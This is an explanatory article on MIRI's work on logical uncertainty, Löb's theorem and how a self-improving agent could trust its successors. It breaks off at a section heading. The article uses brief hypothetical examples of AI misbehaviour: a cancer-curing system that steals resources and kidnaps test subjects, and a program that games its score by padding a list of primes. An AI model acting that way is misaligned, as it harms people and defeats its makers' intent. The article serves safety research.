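# Can a self-improving AI reason safely despite its own logical errors? MIRI's work on logical uncertainty and self-trust

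## The ways a reasoner can be wrong, and why probability theory leaves most of them out

A self-improving AI rewrites its own program or designs a more capable one to replace it. It has to judge whether a proposed change is safe before it has worked out everything the changed program will do. Research on this problem draws on mathematical logic and on probability theory, the standard account of reasoning under uncertainty. Much of it comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit organisation in Berkeley, California, which made this kind of theory its main work from 2013 until about 2017. The research has two recurring subjects. Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about whether a statement is true when logic or computation already settles the answer but the reasoner has not yet worked it out. Self-trust means treating one's own future conclusions as reliable before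 knowing what they are.

Both subjects concern reasoners that can be wrong, and there are several ways of being wrong, which need different remedies.

### Five kinds of failure

The number 91 looks prime, but it equals 7 × 13. There are at least five ways a reasoner can fail to see this, or see it and still put 91 on a list of primes.

A reasoner may not know that 91 is composite (a product of smaller numbers) because it has not yet done the division. Someone who knows the rules of arithmetic but stops after trying 2, 3 and 5 as divisors has made no mistake. For this person, the fact is a *consequence not yet deduced*, and they can deduce it by thinking further, without new information about the world.

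A reasoner can also do a calculation and get it wrong. If it multiplies 7 by 13 and forgets to carry the 2, it gets 71, so 91 seems not to be a multiple of 7. This is an *execution error*, a step that the reasoner's own rules do not permit, whether caused by a bug, a hardware fault or a slip. Experts make these errors too. In *Solving the Problem of Logical Omniscience*, the philosopher Dogramaci (2018) recalls that the first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Andrew Wiles presented in public contained an error.

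A reasoner can also be wrong when every step is valid, because it started from *false or inconsistent axioms*. If it takes as an axiom that any number above 1 is prime when 2, 3 and 5 do not divide it, it can validly deduce that 91 is prime. Rechecking the steps will not reveal the mistake. If the reasoner also keeps the ordinary laws of arithmetic, it can prove that 91 is composite too, so its axioms are inconsistent, and an inconsistent system proves every statement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* gives this as the reason why only consistent systems are of interest.

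A *badly calibrated probability* is a fault in estimates that shows up only over many of them. There are 25 numbers between 2 and 100 that are not divisible by 2, 3 or 5, and 22 of them are prime (all but 49, 77 and 91). The person who stopped after trying 5 can therefore reasonably put the chance that 91 is prime at 88%, even though it is not prime. Someone who gives each of the 25 numbers a 30% chance of being prime is badly calibrated, although no single estimate shows this. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives much the same test, under which a reasoner is not very reliable if the things it puts at 30% happen 80% of the time.

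Finally, a system can reason perfectly toward a *wrongly specified goal*. Suppose a programmer wants a list of primes but scores the program by the length of its list. The program correctly deduces that 91 is composite and prints it anyway, because that makes the list longer. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes a more serious case, in which a very capable system built to cure cancer steals resources and kidnaps test subjects because its goal left out everything its makers took for granted. Greater intelligence does not fix this problem. Soares and Fallenstein point out that people understand what natural selection "intended" sex for and still use contraceptives.

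### Logical omniscience

This list leaves out ordinary ignorance of the world because probability theory handles it well. Soares and Fallenstein describe a black box with one opening for a ball and two exits, containing an elaborate Rube Goldberg machine that determines which exit the ball takes. A reasoner who does not know which machine is in the box lacks a fact about the world. The reasoner can learn that fact by observation, using Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities given new evidence, to decide how far to shift at each stage. But a reasoner who has the complete blueprint may still be unable to say where the ball will come out, because the machine is too intricate to follow in the time available. This is logical uncertainty, which standard probability theory does not account for. A system considering a self-modification faces the same problem, because it has the new version's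 full source code but does not know what that version will do.

The reason lies in the axioms of probability, which Dogramaci states in their usual form. Every logical truth has probability 1. No statement has a negative probability. If two statements are logically incompatible, the probability that either is true is the sum of their separate probabilities. Probabilities are *coherent* if they satisfy these axioms, which requires them to fit all the logical relations between statements.

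Now suppose that A logically implies B. Then B can be true in two incompatible ways: along with A, or without it. So

P(B) = P(A) + P(B and not A),

and since the last term cannot be negative, P(B) is at least as large as P(A). A coherent reasoner is never less sure of a consequence than of the statement that implies it.

The axioms of arithmetic imply that 91 is composite, so a coherent reasoner who is certain of those axioms must give "91 is composite" probability 1 and "91 is prime" probability 0. The estimate of 88% was therefore incoherent, even though it was sensible. Garrabrant and colleagues give a harder example. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is, so a perfect Bayesian must be at least as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. They trace recognition of the problem back at least to I. J. Good in 1950.

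The derivation holds for proofs of any length, so coherence requires *logical omniscience*, which means being certain of every logical consequence of what one believes. By this standard, before Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem, everyone who was certain of the axioms of arithmetic but had doubts about the theorem was irrational. Dogramaci finds that hard to believe.

Requiring only that a reasoner accept whatever follows from its beliefs by one simple step still requires logical omniscience, as Dogramaci explains. Logicians have systems of deduction for first-order logic (the standard logic of "and", "not", "every" and "some") in which chains of simple steps reach every consequence. A reasoner that never omits a simple step would therefore accept every consequence of its beliefs.

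Many Bayesians accept the result and treat logical omniscience as an ideal that people approach to varying degrees. Dogramaci replies that an ideally rational person breaks no norm of rationality, and that "calculate faster" is not such a norm. He builds instead on Ian Hacking's 1967 suggestion that the probability axioms should bind people only where they know the logical facts. The dispute matters less for a machine with a deadline than for philosophers. The machine needs a probability for "91 is prime" before it has finished dividing. Coherence permits only 0, because 91 is 7 × 13, but the machine has not yet found those factors.

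The gap also extends beyond pure mathematics. Bayes' theorem rates a hypothesis partly by how probable the hypothesis made the evidence. The AI Alignment Forum's entry *Logical Uncertainty* observes that calculating this probability requires knowing what the hypothesis implies. If a meteorologist's model takes a week to predict tomorrow's weather, the meteorologist cannot use tomorrow's weather to test the model until the prediction is ready.

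Probability theory has little more to offer on the other failures. A coherent assignment is a finished table of numbers, so it has no steps in which an execution error could occur. Coherence prevents a reasoner from being certain of every axiom in an inconsistent set, but it allows permanent certainty in axioms that are consistent but false, because Bayes' theorem never moves a probability away from 1. The theory does not cover goals. It deals partly with calibration, which coherence does not guarantee but which a Bayesian can usually improve by continuing to observe coins or weather. For a question about 91, there is nothing to improve, because the theory assumes that the reasoner already has the answer.

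### Proof, soundness and consistency

The work on self-trust uses a few terms from logic. A *formal system* consists of axioms and rules of inference precise enough for a machine to check whether a text is a proof. The standard example is Peano arithmetic, whose axioms describe zero, the step from each natural number to the next, addition and multiplication. It also has an induction axiom for every property its language can express: if 0 has the property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then all natural numbers have it.

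Logicians write □A for "A is provable in a given system", a notation that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* explains in full. They give statements and proofs numerical codes, which turns □A into a statement of arithmetic, so Peano arithmetic can prove things about its own proofs. □A means that a proof of A that follows the rules exists, so a faulty program that prints "A, proved" does not make □A true.

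A system is *consistent* if it never proves both a statement and its negation. It is *sound* if everything it proves is true. Soundness is the stronger property, since a statement and its negation cannot both be true.

Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem (1931) states that a consistent formal system with enough arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. If □A means "the system can prove A" and ⊥ is a contradiction such as 0 = 1, then the system's consistency is written ¬□⊥, "there is no proof of a contradiction". A stronger system can sometimes prove this statement, though not its own consistency. Because Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, the false axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent" can be added to it without creating a contradiction. The enlarged system is consistent but unsound, so valid deduction within it will never expose the error by reaching a contradiction.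 A system also cannot prove in general that it is sound, meaning that everything it proves is true. That claim is expressed as □A → A for every statement A, and the instance for ⊥ is equivalent to the consistency statement. Löb's theorem (1955) establishes exactly which instances a system can prove.

### What MIRI set out to do

MIRI began in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, on the assumption that greater intelligence would mean greater morality. Its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky decided that this assumption was wrong, and around 2003 the organisation turned to making such systems safe. Soares and Fallenstein's agenda for MIRI divides this problem into three parts. "Highly reliable agent designs" covers how to build a system that dependably pursues whatever goals it has. "Error-tolerant agent designs" covers how to correct the mistakes a system's makers will inevitably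 make, including corrigibility, an AI's disposition to accept such correction. "Value specification" covers which goals to choose and how a machine could learn them.

Logical uncertainty comes under the heading of reliability, along with decision theory, *Vingean reflection* and the problem of how an agent can model a world that contains itself. Vingean reflection means reasoning about a smarter successor in general terms, without predicting its particular actions. It is named after Vernor Vinge, who emphasised how hard it is for people to foresee what a smarter-than-human mind would do. In *A Guide to MIRI’s Research*, Soares says the resulting work looks much more like pure mathematics than software engineering.

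The agenda covers the five kinds of failure unevenly. Logical uncertainty includes both consequences not yet deduced and badly calibrated probabilities. Doubts about axioms come up under Vingean reflection, when one agent asks whether another agent's logic is consistent. Wrongly specified goals fall under value specification, and error tolerance is largely about getting a chance to correct them. Execution errors have no topic of their own. They would fit best under program verification, the use of mathematical proof to show that a program meets its specification. Soares and Fallenstein call verification "absolutely crucial" for extremely reliable programs but leave it out, mainly because many other people were already working on it. This division of labour is reasonable, but it means MIRI's theorems usually concern agents whose programs run as written.

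In 2016 MIRI added a second research agenda, centred on machine learning. *Aligning advanced AI with human interests*, MIRI's overview of both agendas, calls the older one "high reliability focus" and the newer one "error tolerance focus". MIRI then moved to more engineering-heavy research. Its leaders judged in 2020 that this research had largely failed, and in 2023 MIRI made policy and public communication its top priority. MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) reports papers on technical AI governance and a sample treaty for a global halt to frontier AI development.

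### Why self-improvement raises the stakes

An ordinary program that mistakes 91 for a prime returns one wrong answer. But when a self-modifying system makes a comparable mistake about a change to itself, the error becomes part of the code that evaluates the next change, and it may remove the check that would have caught it. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that if a system becomes superintelligent (more capable than the best human minds in practically every field) by modifying itself, its effect on the world depends "entirely" on how correctly the original version reasoned about its modifications.

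"Entirely" is too strong if people can still intervene, or if a later version can find and repair an inherited fault. But small error rates still compound quickly. If each revision has an independent 1% chance of introducing a harmful fault that is never repaired, the chance of at least one such fault over 100 revisions is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

A parent system cannot check its successor's behaviour case by case. If it could work out everything the successor would do in every situation, the successor would not be any smarter than the parent. Soares and Fallenstein compare a military drone with an artificial general. Engineers could use existing verification techniques to make sure that the drone obeys certain rules of engagement, but the general has to run an entire war, and it is useful because it finds strategies that nobody thought of beforehand. The parent therefore has to rely on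 general arguments about how the successor reasons. For such an important decision, Soares and Fallenstein think something close to formal proof may be desirable, which people already often use for autopilot software. So MIRI began with agents that act only on what they can prove, although it expected real systems to reason mostly with probabilities.

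## Why an agent that acts on proofs cannot vouch for its own logic

Yudkowsky and his collaborator Marcello Herreshoff described such an agent in 2013. It works in a formal system T, such as Peano arithmetic, and takes an action only after proving in T that the action achieves its goal. They asked whether this agent could approve a successor that follows the same rule and uses T. In general it cannot, because of the theorem about proofs that Martin Löb published in 1955.

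MIRI's *New report* (2015), which announces a technical paper on Vingean reflection, explains that the organisation chose this model because the usual alternative, expected utility maximisation, fits the problem badly. An agent that maximises expected utility scores each option by the value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. To score the option of building a particular successor, it would have to predict the successor's particular actions, which it cannot do if the successor is smarter. Proofs instead allow a parent to reason about a successor's actions in general.

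### Approving a successor without predicting it

Suppose an agent wants to print a list of numbers that contains no composites. It prints a number only after finding a proof in T that the number is prime. It is considering a successor that follows the same rule but searches for proofs more cleverly, and so will find primes that the original agent never would.

The parent cannot check the successor's output number by number, because it does not know which numbers the successor will print. But it can read the successor's source code and see that the printing routine runs only when it receives a valid proof. So the parent can prove a statement about all numbers at once:

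(1) For every n, if the successor prints n, then T proves that n is prime.

This is Vingean reflection in miniature: the parent knows the rule behind the successor's actions without knowing the actions. To approve the successor, however, it needs something slightly different:

(2) For every n, if the successor prints n, then n is prime.

The gap between them is the statement "if T proves that n is prime, then n is prime". In provability logic this is □φ → φ, where φ is "n is prime". It expresses the soundness of T for statements of this kind. The parent has to prove this statement in T because it acts only on proofs in T.

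A successor that tested every number by trial division would cause no difficulty, because T can prove that trial division works. The difficulty comes from letting the successor act on any valid proof, including proofs by methods the parent has never considered, but that freedom is also the main reason to build the successor.

The same gap appears in a more flexible design by Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*. Their agent has a fallback action, which can be as modest as doing nothing, and a clever component called the suggester, which looks for something better. The agent does not have to trust the suggester. When the suggester proposes an action a after an observation o, it must attach a proof in T that

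EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, fallback),

where EU is expected utility. The agent checks the proof and takes the fallback if the proof fails.

Rewriting itself is an action like any other for the agent, so the suggester must prove that the rewrite is at least as good as the fallback. Suppose the rewrite produces another agent of the same design, whose fallback is provably at least as good as the old one. The suggester can prove from the source code that the new agent will always either take its fallback or act on a proof in T that some other action is at least as good. To complete its own proof, the suggester must still infer from "T proves that the action is at least as good" that the action is at least as good.

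The agent's designers also had to take this step when they decided that the design was safe, and they relied on their belief that T was sound. Fallenstein and Soares want the agent to be able to justify its successor by the same argument that people used to justify the agent. To do so, the agent would have to prove that T is sound, which its designers only had to believe.

### Löb's theorem

Löb was answering a question that the logician Leon Henkin had asked in 1952. Gödel had constructed a sentence that asserts its own unprovability and had shown that Peano arithmetic cannot prove it. Henkin asked about a sentence that asserts its own provability. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, Löb's answer covered far more than Henkin's sentence:

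If T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.

T proves "if φ is provable, then φ is true" only when it already proves φ, which makes the guarantee unnecessary. Henkin's sentence asserts its own provability, so T proves this conditional for it and therefore proves the sentence itself.

The proof uses three facts about provability, which Löb set out in the same paper:

- If T proves A, then T proves □A.
- T proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B), so provable statements can be combined in the ordinary way.
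- T proves □A → □□A. If something is provable, then it is provable that it is provable.

It also uses a self-referential sentence. For any φ, Gödel's numerical coding yields a sentence L that T proves equivalent to □L → φ ("if L is provable, then φ"). The argument then takes six steps.

1. T proves L → (□L → φ), because of how L was constructed.
2. T therefore proves that this implication is provable. Combining provable statements gives □L → (□□L → □φ).
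3. T also proves □L → □□L, so it proves □L → □φ.
4. Now suppose that T proves □φ → φ. Together with step 3, this gives □L → φ.
5. But □L → φ is equivalent to L. So T proves L, and therefore also □L.
6. From □L and □L → φ, T proves φ.

The first three steps work for any φ. The argument uses self-trust only at step 4, and two steps later φ has a proof, even if φ is false.

In the list-of-primes example, T can prove that 91 is composite by multiplying 7 by 13. If T is consistent, it therefore does not prove that 91 is prime, and by Löb's theorem it cannot prove "if T proves that 91 is prime, then 91 is prime". Since T proves that 91 is not prime, proving this implication would let T prove that it contains no proof of "91 is prime". An inconsistent system proves everything, so T would be proving its own consistency, which Gödel's second theorem rules out. The parent knows that 91 is composite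 and that its successor prints only what T proves prime, but it cannot conclude from this that the successor will never print 91.

A formal system can include its own soundness as an axiom, but it then proves □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1, so by Löb's theorem it proves 0 = 1, and from that everything else. Fallenstein and Soares show that if their agent used such a system, T would prove that every possible action is at least as good as the new fallback, which makes the fallback the worst policy available. The proof check would therefore no longer exclude any action.

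The *Löbian obstacle* is that a consistent agent that acts only on proofs cannot prove that everything an equally strong successor proves is true. It cannot prove this of a stronger successor either, because it would then also prove its own system sound. The agent can approve a successor with a suitably weaker system, but then each generation uses a weaker system than the one before.

### How much the obstacle rules out

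The obstacle prevents a parent agent from guaranteeing in advance every proof its successor might find. The parent can still check a particular proof line by line and draw the conclusion itself. But a parent that has rewritten itself is no longer there to check proofs. If it stays to check every one, it still makes the final decision on every action.

The obstacle also gives no reason to think that T is wrong. Everything that Peano arithmetic proves about the natural numbers is true, but Peano arithmetic cannot prove this. A proof in T of T's own soundness would also give little assurance, because T could prove its own soundness only if it were inconsistent, so an engineer who saw such a proof should stop using T.

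Some critics think the obstacle rests on a confusion. According to *escaping the loebian obstacle*, a post on the forum LessWrong, an agent must already believe its logic is sound, because otherwise it would have no reason to act on its proofs. This belief lies outside the logic, so Löb's theorem does not apply to it, and it covers proofs in the same logic from any source, including other agents.

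An agent's belief that its logic, T, is sound has to play some part in its decision to build a successor, so it isn't enough for the agent to act on its proofs as if T were sound. If the agent can act on "T is sound" as well as on the theorems of T, it is using a larger system, T plus that belief. A successor of the same design uses the larger system too, so the parent now has to vouch for the larger system. As long as that system still meets Löb's three conditions, Löb's theorem applies to it just as it did to T. The extra belief does allow the agent to approve a successor that uses T alone, but that successor is weaker than the agent itself.

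Another doubt is whether this problem matters outside formal logic. Fallenstein and Soares agree that logic is a poor tool for reasoning about the physical world, but they think it suits source code, and they expect self-improving systems to use it when they need to be very sure of some property of a future version. They also give an example without formal logic, the *procrastination paradox*. An agent wants a button pressed and does not care when. It can press the button now, or wait and face the same choice again with its code unchanged. It reasons that if it waits, next time it will either press the button or have found a good argument that the button will get pressed later. It concludes that the button will get pressed either way, so it waits. The same reasoning applies at every later step, so the agent never presses the button.

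The mistake here is trusting one's own later reasoning too much. The Löbian obstacle is useful in this case because it prevents that mistake. An agent that uses ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, cannot prove that its later self's proofs are reliable, so it cannot complete the argument for waiting and presses the button. Probabilities change the problem, though how far is a separate question. Soares and Fallenstein report in their agenda that many of the Gödelian difficulties carry over to early probabilistic logics. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Stuart Armstrong with noting that the Löbian obstacle does not apply to agents that reason probabilistically.

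### Systems that are accurate and trusted

A person can believe that a system is sound even when the system cannot prove it. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, build a theorem on this difference. Their result depends heavily on four definitions:

- An *AI system* takes an instance of a task and either solves it or abstains, for example by answering "don't know". It may behave randomly.
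- A system is *accurate* if it makes no false claims. On every instance it either answers correctly or abstains, and a randomised system must be correct whenever it answers at all.
- A set of people H *trusts* a system if every person in H assumes that the system is accurate.
- A system is a *human-level reasoning system* if, whenever a human has a provably correct solution to an instance, the system has a non-zero probability of solving it too.

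Panigrahy and Sharan prove that a system that is both accurate and trusted cannot be a human-level reasoning system. Accuracy is a property of the system, while trust is an assumption people make about it. People may trust an inaccurate system because their tests missed something, or distrust an accurate one because nobody has the tools to show that it is accurate.

One of their tasks is to decide whether a program halts on every input. Let A be a system for this task. In the simplest case, A is deterministic and always finishes. Let G be a program that runs A to check whether G always halts. If A outputs "yes", G loops forever, and if A outputs anything else, G stops. That "yes" would be false, so an accurate A never outputs it. G therefore always halts, but A cannot report this. Anyone who trusts A can follow this reasoning and conclude that G halts. The full proof also covers systems that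 are randomised or might never finish. It gives G a record of one of A's runs to inspect, so G does not have to run A.

An accurate A fails on G whether or not anybody trusts it. People who trust A can take its accuracy as a premise and go from "if A is accurate, then G halts" to "G halts". A good theorem prover could prove the conditional too, but when A is the prover itself, it could not go on to conclude that G halts. This is the Löbian obstacle again. If people are wrong about A, G may loop for ever.

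A second machine that assumed A was accurate could solve G just as a person does, so the theorem does not show that people reason better than machines. The philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose drew that kind of conclusion from Gödel's work, and a standard objection is that people cannot be certain of their own soundness either. Panigrahy and Sharan make a narrower claim, about only those systems that are accurate and trusted. Retraining A to handle G does not help for long, because the retrained system has its own G.

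"Human-level" is also a very strict standard here, because a single failure disqualifies a system, even one that could verify every program anyone has ever wanted to run. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that their results describe the worst case, but suggest that general-purpose systems may plausibly encounter tasks that refer to the systems themselves. A self-modifying system would encounter such a task whenever it assessed new code that calls its own verifier. But ordinary code, unlike G, would not normally be written to do the opposite of what the verifier predicts.

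The limitation also applies to whether a program halts within a time limit. For any limit of N steps, there is a program that does not halt within it, and people who trust A have a proof of this whose length does not grow with N. Yet A must answer "don't know" unless it runs for nearly N steps itself. A similar theorem applies to whether a program ever enters certain "harmful" states, provided that A always finishes and never enters such states itself.

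Panigrahy and Sharan also try requiring a form of calibration instead of accuracy. If A answers "halts" with some probability p above zero, the program's real chance of halting must be within 0.25 of p. The program that defeats this version runs A on the program's own code many times to estimate whether p is above one half, then loops if it seems to be and halts otherwise. Every p above zero then breaks the rule. A calibrated system that always finishes can therefore never answer "halts" about this program, although the program halts at least 99% of the time. But this rule applies to each program separately, whereas people usually judge calibration over many questions, where one badly misjudged program would barely affect the result.

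## Partial ways for a proof-based agent to trust its successor

Löb's theorem prevents an agent from trusting a successor whose logic is as strong as its own, but the agent can still trust one whose logic is weaker. In the simplest fix, the agent starts with a stronger logic than it needs and switches to a slightly weaker one each time it rewrites itself.

### Handing down a weaker system

Let T₀ be Peano arithmetic. For every property φ, T₁ adds to T₀ the axiom that, for every n, if T₀ proves φ(n), then φ(n) is true. T₂ extends T₁ in the same way, with axioms about T₁'s proofs. If Peano arithmetic is sound, so are T₁ and T₂.

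Suppose the earlier program, which must keep composites off its list of primes, prints a number or hands over to a new version only after proving that the action is safe, meaning that it will not lead to a composite on the list. Version A uses T₂. It reads the source code of version B, which follows the same rule with T₁, and proves that B acts only when T₁ proves the action safe. The extra axioms of T₂ then let A conclude that those actions are safe, so A hands over to B. The same argument lets B hand over to version C, which uses T₀.

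C has no axiom about the soundness of any system, so it cannot approve version D, even if D is C with a faster search routine. It can keep running unchanged, or build something that needs no trust in proofs, such as a program that does trial division.

Starting at a higher level only delays this. An agent that starts with T₁₀₀₀ can hand over a thousand times, and a system that often makes small changes to itself could use those up quickly. An infinite stack of levels does not help either, because an agent that trusts every numbered level must still choose a particular one for its successor, and only finitely many levels lie below that one.

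Each step down also reduces mathematical ability. In the hydra game, a player cuts heads off a branching monster that grows new branches after each cut, and the player eventually wins with any strategy. Peano arithmetic can prove this for hydras of any particular height, but not for all heights at once. T₁ can prove the general statement because it can show that T₀ has a proof for every height, and its axioms imply that what those proofs establish is true. So B can prove something about hydras that C cannot.

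### Chains of trust that do not run out

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's 2013 paper on the Löbian obstacle also gives two constructions in which the chain of successors never ends and no agent falls below a fixed level of strength. Both avoid a problem with the obvious approach, an endless sequence of systems U₀, U₁, U₂, ... in which each system's axioms state that the next system is sound.

But these systems differ only in their numbering. Adding 1 to every index in a U₀ proof turns it into a U₁ proof. U₀ can prove this, so it can prove that U₁ proves whatever U₀ proves. U₀ also has axioms stating that whatever U₁ proves is true. U₀ can therefore prove that whatever U₀ proves is true, so by Löb's theorem it is inconsistent.

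In Herreshoff's construction, known as Marcello's Waterfall, Uₙ treats Uₙ₊₁ as sound only if n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in set theory. A routine check settles this for any particular n, so each agent can approve the next. But proving that the condition holds for *every* n would prove that set theory is consistent, which cannot be done in Peano arithmetic. The renumbering argument therefore fails, and the systems are consistent.

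They also prove that set theory is inconsistent, which almost every mathematician thinks is false. U₀ can prove that if the condition held for every n, the renumbering argument would work and produce a contradiction. U₀ therefore proves that the condition fails for some n, and any such failure would make set theory inconsistent. The agent gets an endless line of successors by using a system that is consistent but unsound.

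Fallenstein's construction, *parametric polymorphism*, lets every agent use the same system. It adds to T a constant k, which stands for some natural number without specifying which. Call the result Tₖ. Its new axioms have the form

if k > 0 and Tₖ proves φ(k), then φ(k − 1).

A proof in Tₖ therefore counts as reliable, but for one step fewer than it promises.

Suppose each agent acts only after proving in Tₖ that no composite will appear on the list now or in the next k steps. The parent is considering a handover, which prints nothing, so its own step is safe. If k is 0, that is all it has to prove. If k is above 0, it must also prove that the next k steps are safe. It knows that the successor, acting one step later, will have a proof covering that step and the k steps after it. From this the parent can conclude that the list stays free of composites for the successor's step and k − 1 steps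 more, which together are the k steps it needed. The successor can use the same argument for its own successor, and so on without end. Researchers call this *tiling*, meaning that the agent is willing to build successors that keep its goals and its way of deciding.

Tₖ is consistent if the axioms of T are true of the natural numbers. When k = 0, the new axioms require nothing. If they all hold when k = n, then everything Tₖ proves is true when k = n, which is what the axioms require when k = n + 1. So the axioms hold however large k is.

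A person who sees this can conclude that no composite will ever appear, but the agent can conclude only that none will appear for k steps, and it does not know what k is. It is unclear what k would mean for a real system. *Vingean Reflection*, a forum post on the problems left open after a MIRI workshop, adds that the agent trusts an exact copy of itself about later decisions but not about the present one. So if a copy has just worked through the same difficult choice, the agent cannot save time by doing what the copy did. Agents in the waterfall, by contrast, trust only a modified version of themselves, so they want to rewrite themselves whenever they examine their own code.

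A later proposal, *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem*, sets a weaker requirement. Agent X accepts a successor Y if Peano arithmetic proves that Y cannot lose in fewer steps than X. X can always accept itself, since it cannot lose sooner than itself. The argument that X never loses proceeds one step at a time. If X cannot lose in one step, neither can Y, so X cannot lose in two steps, and so on. The designers have to assume that Peano arithmetic is sound to make this argument, but X does not, because it only has to compare two programs.

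### Leaving the task to the next version

The waterfall's endless chain of trust brings back the procrastination paradox, in which an agent keeps putting off pressing a button because it expects a later version of itself to press it. The agent using U₀ knows that the next agent will either press the button or have a proof in U₁ that the button will get pressed. It trusts U₁, so it waits, and every later agent does the same. Each system in the chain is consistent, so the agents never derive a contradiction that would reveal the mistake.

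Parametric polymorphism avoids this because the agent does not know the value of a parameter, k. Suppose the agent must prove that someone will press the button within k steps. If k is above 0, it can trust its successor to do so. But it cannot rule out that k is 0, which would mean the button must be pressed now, so it presses the button itself. In this simple version, the agent would also refuse sensible delays, which makes the method better suited to preventing harm than to completing a task later.

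*Vingean Reflection* also reports that a modified waterfall, the "consistency waterfall", avoids the paradox. Trusting a successor's consistency is weaker than trusting its soundness. Ordinary arithmetic proves that 91 is composite, so a consistent system that includes it can't prove that 91 is prime. But a consistent system can prove "the button will eventually get pressed" even if nobody ever presses it, because no finite amount of waiting refutes that claim. An agent that trusts only its successor's consistency can therefore rely on proofs that nothing bad will happen, but not on proofs that something will eventually get done.

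Some readers doubt that the paradox needs solving. In a comment on the AI Alignment Forum post *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox*, one reader points out that the reasoning has an inductive step but no base case. The button does get pressed if the universe is finite, or if the first agent builds in some quantity that must fall with each successor and cannot fall forever. That seems right, and an engineer could set a deadline. But a deadline still permits delay until the last moment, and an agent whose logic accepts the circular argument may use it where nobody thought to set a deadline.

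### Acting on what may be asserted

The mathematician Nik Weaver, who attended a MIRI workshop in December 2013, took a different approach. His *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) considers a machine that may take a certain action once it has established a statement A. The machine builds an assistant that uses the same logic, and the assistant reports a proof of A. The machine now knows that A is provable, but by Löb's theorem it cannot in general infer A. It has to check the proof line by line, even though it already knows the check will succeed.

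Weaver shows that it is not enough to let the machine act on "A is provable" as well as on A. The machine might prove "either A is true or A is provable" without being able to prove either half. Or it might need A(n) to hold for every n, but be able to prove only that every A(n) has a proof. A consistent system cannot always infer the first from the second. For example, let A(n) be "n does not encode a proof of 0 = 1". If n does not encode such a proof, a finite check shows this. If it does, the system is inconsistent and proves everything. Either way A(n) has a proof, and the system can prove this for every n. If it could then conclude that A(n) holds for every n, it would have proved its own consistency.

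Weaver's solution adds a new predicate, "assertible". A statement is assertible if there is a perfect rational justification for it, whether or not that justification is a proof in some particular formal system. The main axioms are:

- If A, then A is assertible.
- If A → B is assertible and A is assertible, then B is assertible.
- If A(n) is assertible for each n, then "A(n) for every n" is assertible.

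Weaver leaves out "if A is assertible, then A", the converse of the first axiom, because it would affirm every justification at once, including those that depend on the converse itself. For statements about assertibility, he also gives up the law of excluded middle, by which every statement is either true or not true.

One further axiom makes all the system's main axioms assertible. Each inference leads from assertible statements to another assertible statement, so by going through a proof line by line, the system proves that all its theorems are assertible. It also proves that its own consistency is assertible. Löb's theorem does not make the system inconsistent, because the system cannot infer A from "A is assertible".

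To use this, Weaver adds a rule outside the logic that whenever A permits an action, "A is assertible" permits it too. The machine can now act on its assistant's report and in the two awkward cases. The drawback is that it acts as if A were true without being able to conclude that A is true.

This works for an assistant that only proves theorems. Approving a successor that acts for itself is harder, because the parent must approve all the successor's future judgements together. Weaver suggests either forbidding the successor to act or using an infinite list of constants κ₁, κ₂, κ₃, …, where each is 1 more than the next. The parent acts when it can prove that the action makes the goal "assertible to degree κ₁", meaning that it is assertible that it is assertible, and so on κ₁ times. The successor needs degree κ₂. From the successor's proof, the parent can infer that it is assertible that the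 goal is assertible to degree κ₂, which makes the goal assertible to degree κ₁.

No list of ordinary natural numbers can decrease forever. The axioms are still consistent, because any proof uses only finitely many of them. But they hold only if the κs are "nonstandard" numbers, larger than every ordinary one. Weaver admits that this is odd and doubts that the problem, as posed, has a more natural solution.

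### Giving up introspection

Löb's theorem can also cause trouble in logics of knowledge and belief, which philosophers and game theorists use to model rational agents. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) lists what is needed to derive the theorem for a notion such as belief. The agent must be able to consider self-referential sentences. It must believe every theorem, and believe B if it believes A and A → B. It must also have *positive introspection*, meaning that if it believes A, it believes that it believes A.

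The standard logic of belief, KD45, includes positive introspection and an axiom that beliefs never contradict each other. Given self-reference, the agent believes that it believes no contradiction, so by Löb's theorem it believes one. The standard logic of knowledge, S5, has the Truth axiom: whatever an agent knows is true. It also has *negative introspection*: if an agent does not know something, it knows that it does not. Together these imply positive introspection, and by Löb's theorem the agent then "knows" every statement, true or false. Ahrenbach finds the same problem in Jaakko Hintikka's weaker logic of knowledge, S4, and in Kraus and Lehmann's combined logic of knowledge and belief.

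Ahrenbach's two replacement logics drop positive and negative introspection for both knowledge and belief, but keep the Truth axiom and the consistency of belief. In the first logic, an agent that believes A can't also believe that it doesn't know A. The second is weaker and only rules out the agent knowing that it doesn't know A. Ahrenbach shows that in the first logic, an agent can believe "if I believe A, then A is true" without being forced to believe A.

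This helps with belief, but the treatment of knowledge still fails. Let G be the sentence "the agent does not know G". If the agent knew G, then G would be true by the Truth axiom, so the agent would not know it. Therefore the agent does not know G. This conclusion is G itself, so G is a theorem, and an agent that knows every theorem must know G, which is a contradiction. The logician Richard Montague published an argument of this kind in 1963, and it does not use introspection. To escape it, Ahrenbach would have to weaken the Truth axiom, weaken the rule that agents know every theorem, or exclude sentences like G. However, he insists that a logic for humanlike agents must allow self-reference.

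A proof-based agent also cannot avoid positive introspection. If "the agent believes A" means that Peano arithmetic proves A, then positive introspection is one of the three facts about provability that Löb used, and choosing different axioms for belief cannot remove it. Ahrenbach's logics could describe an agent whose beliefs are something other than theorems, but they do not give it a way to evaluate a successor.

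### An implementation in a theorem prover

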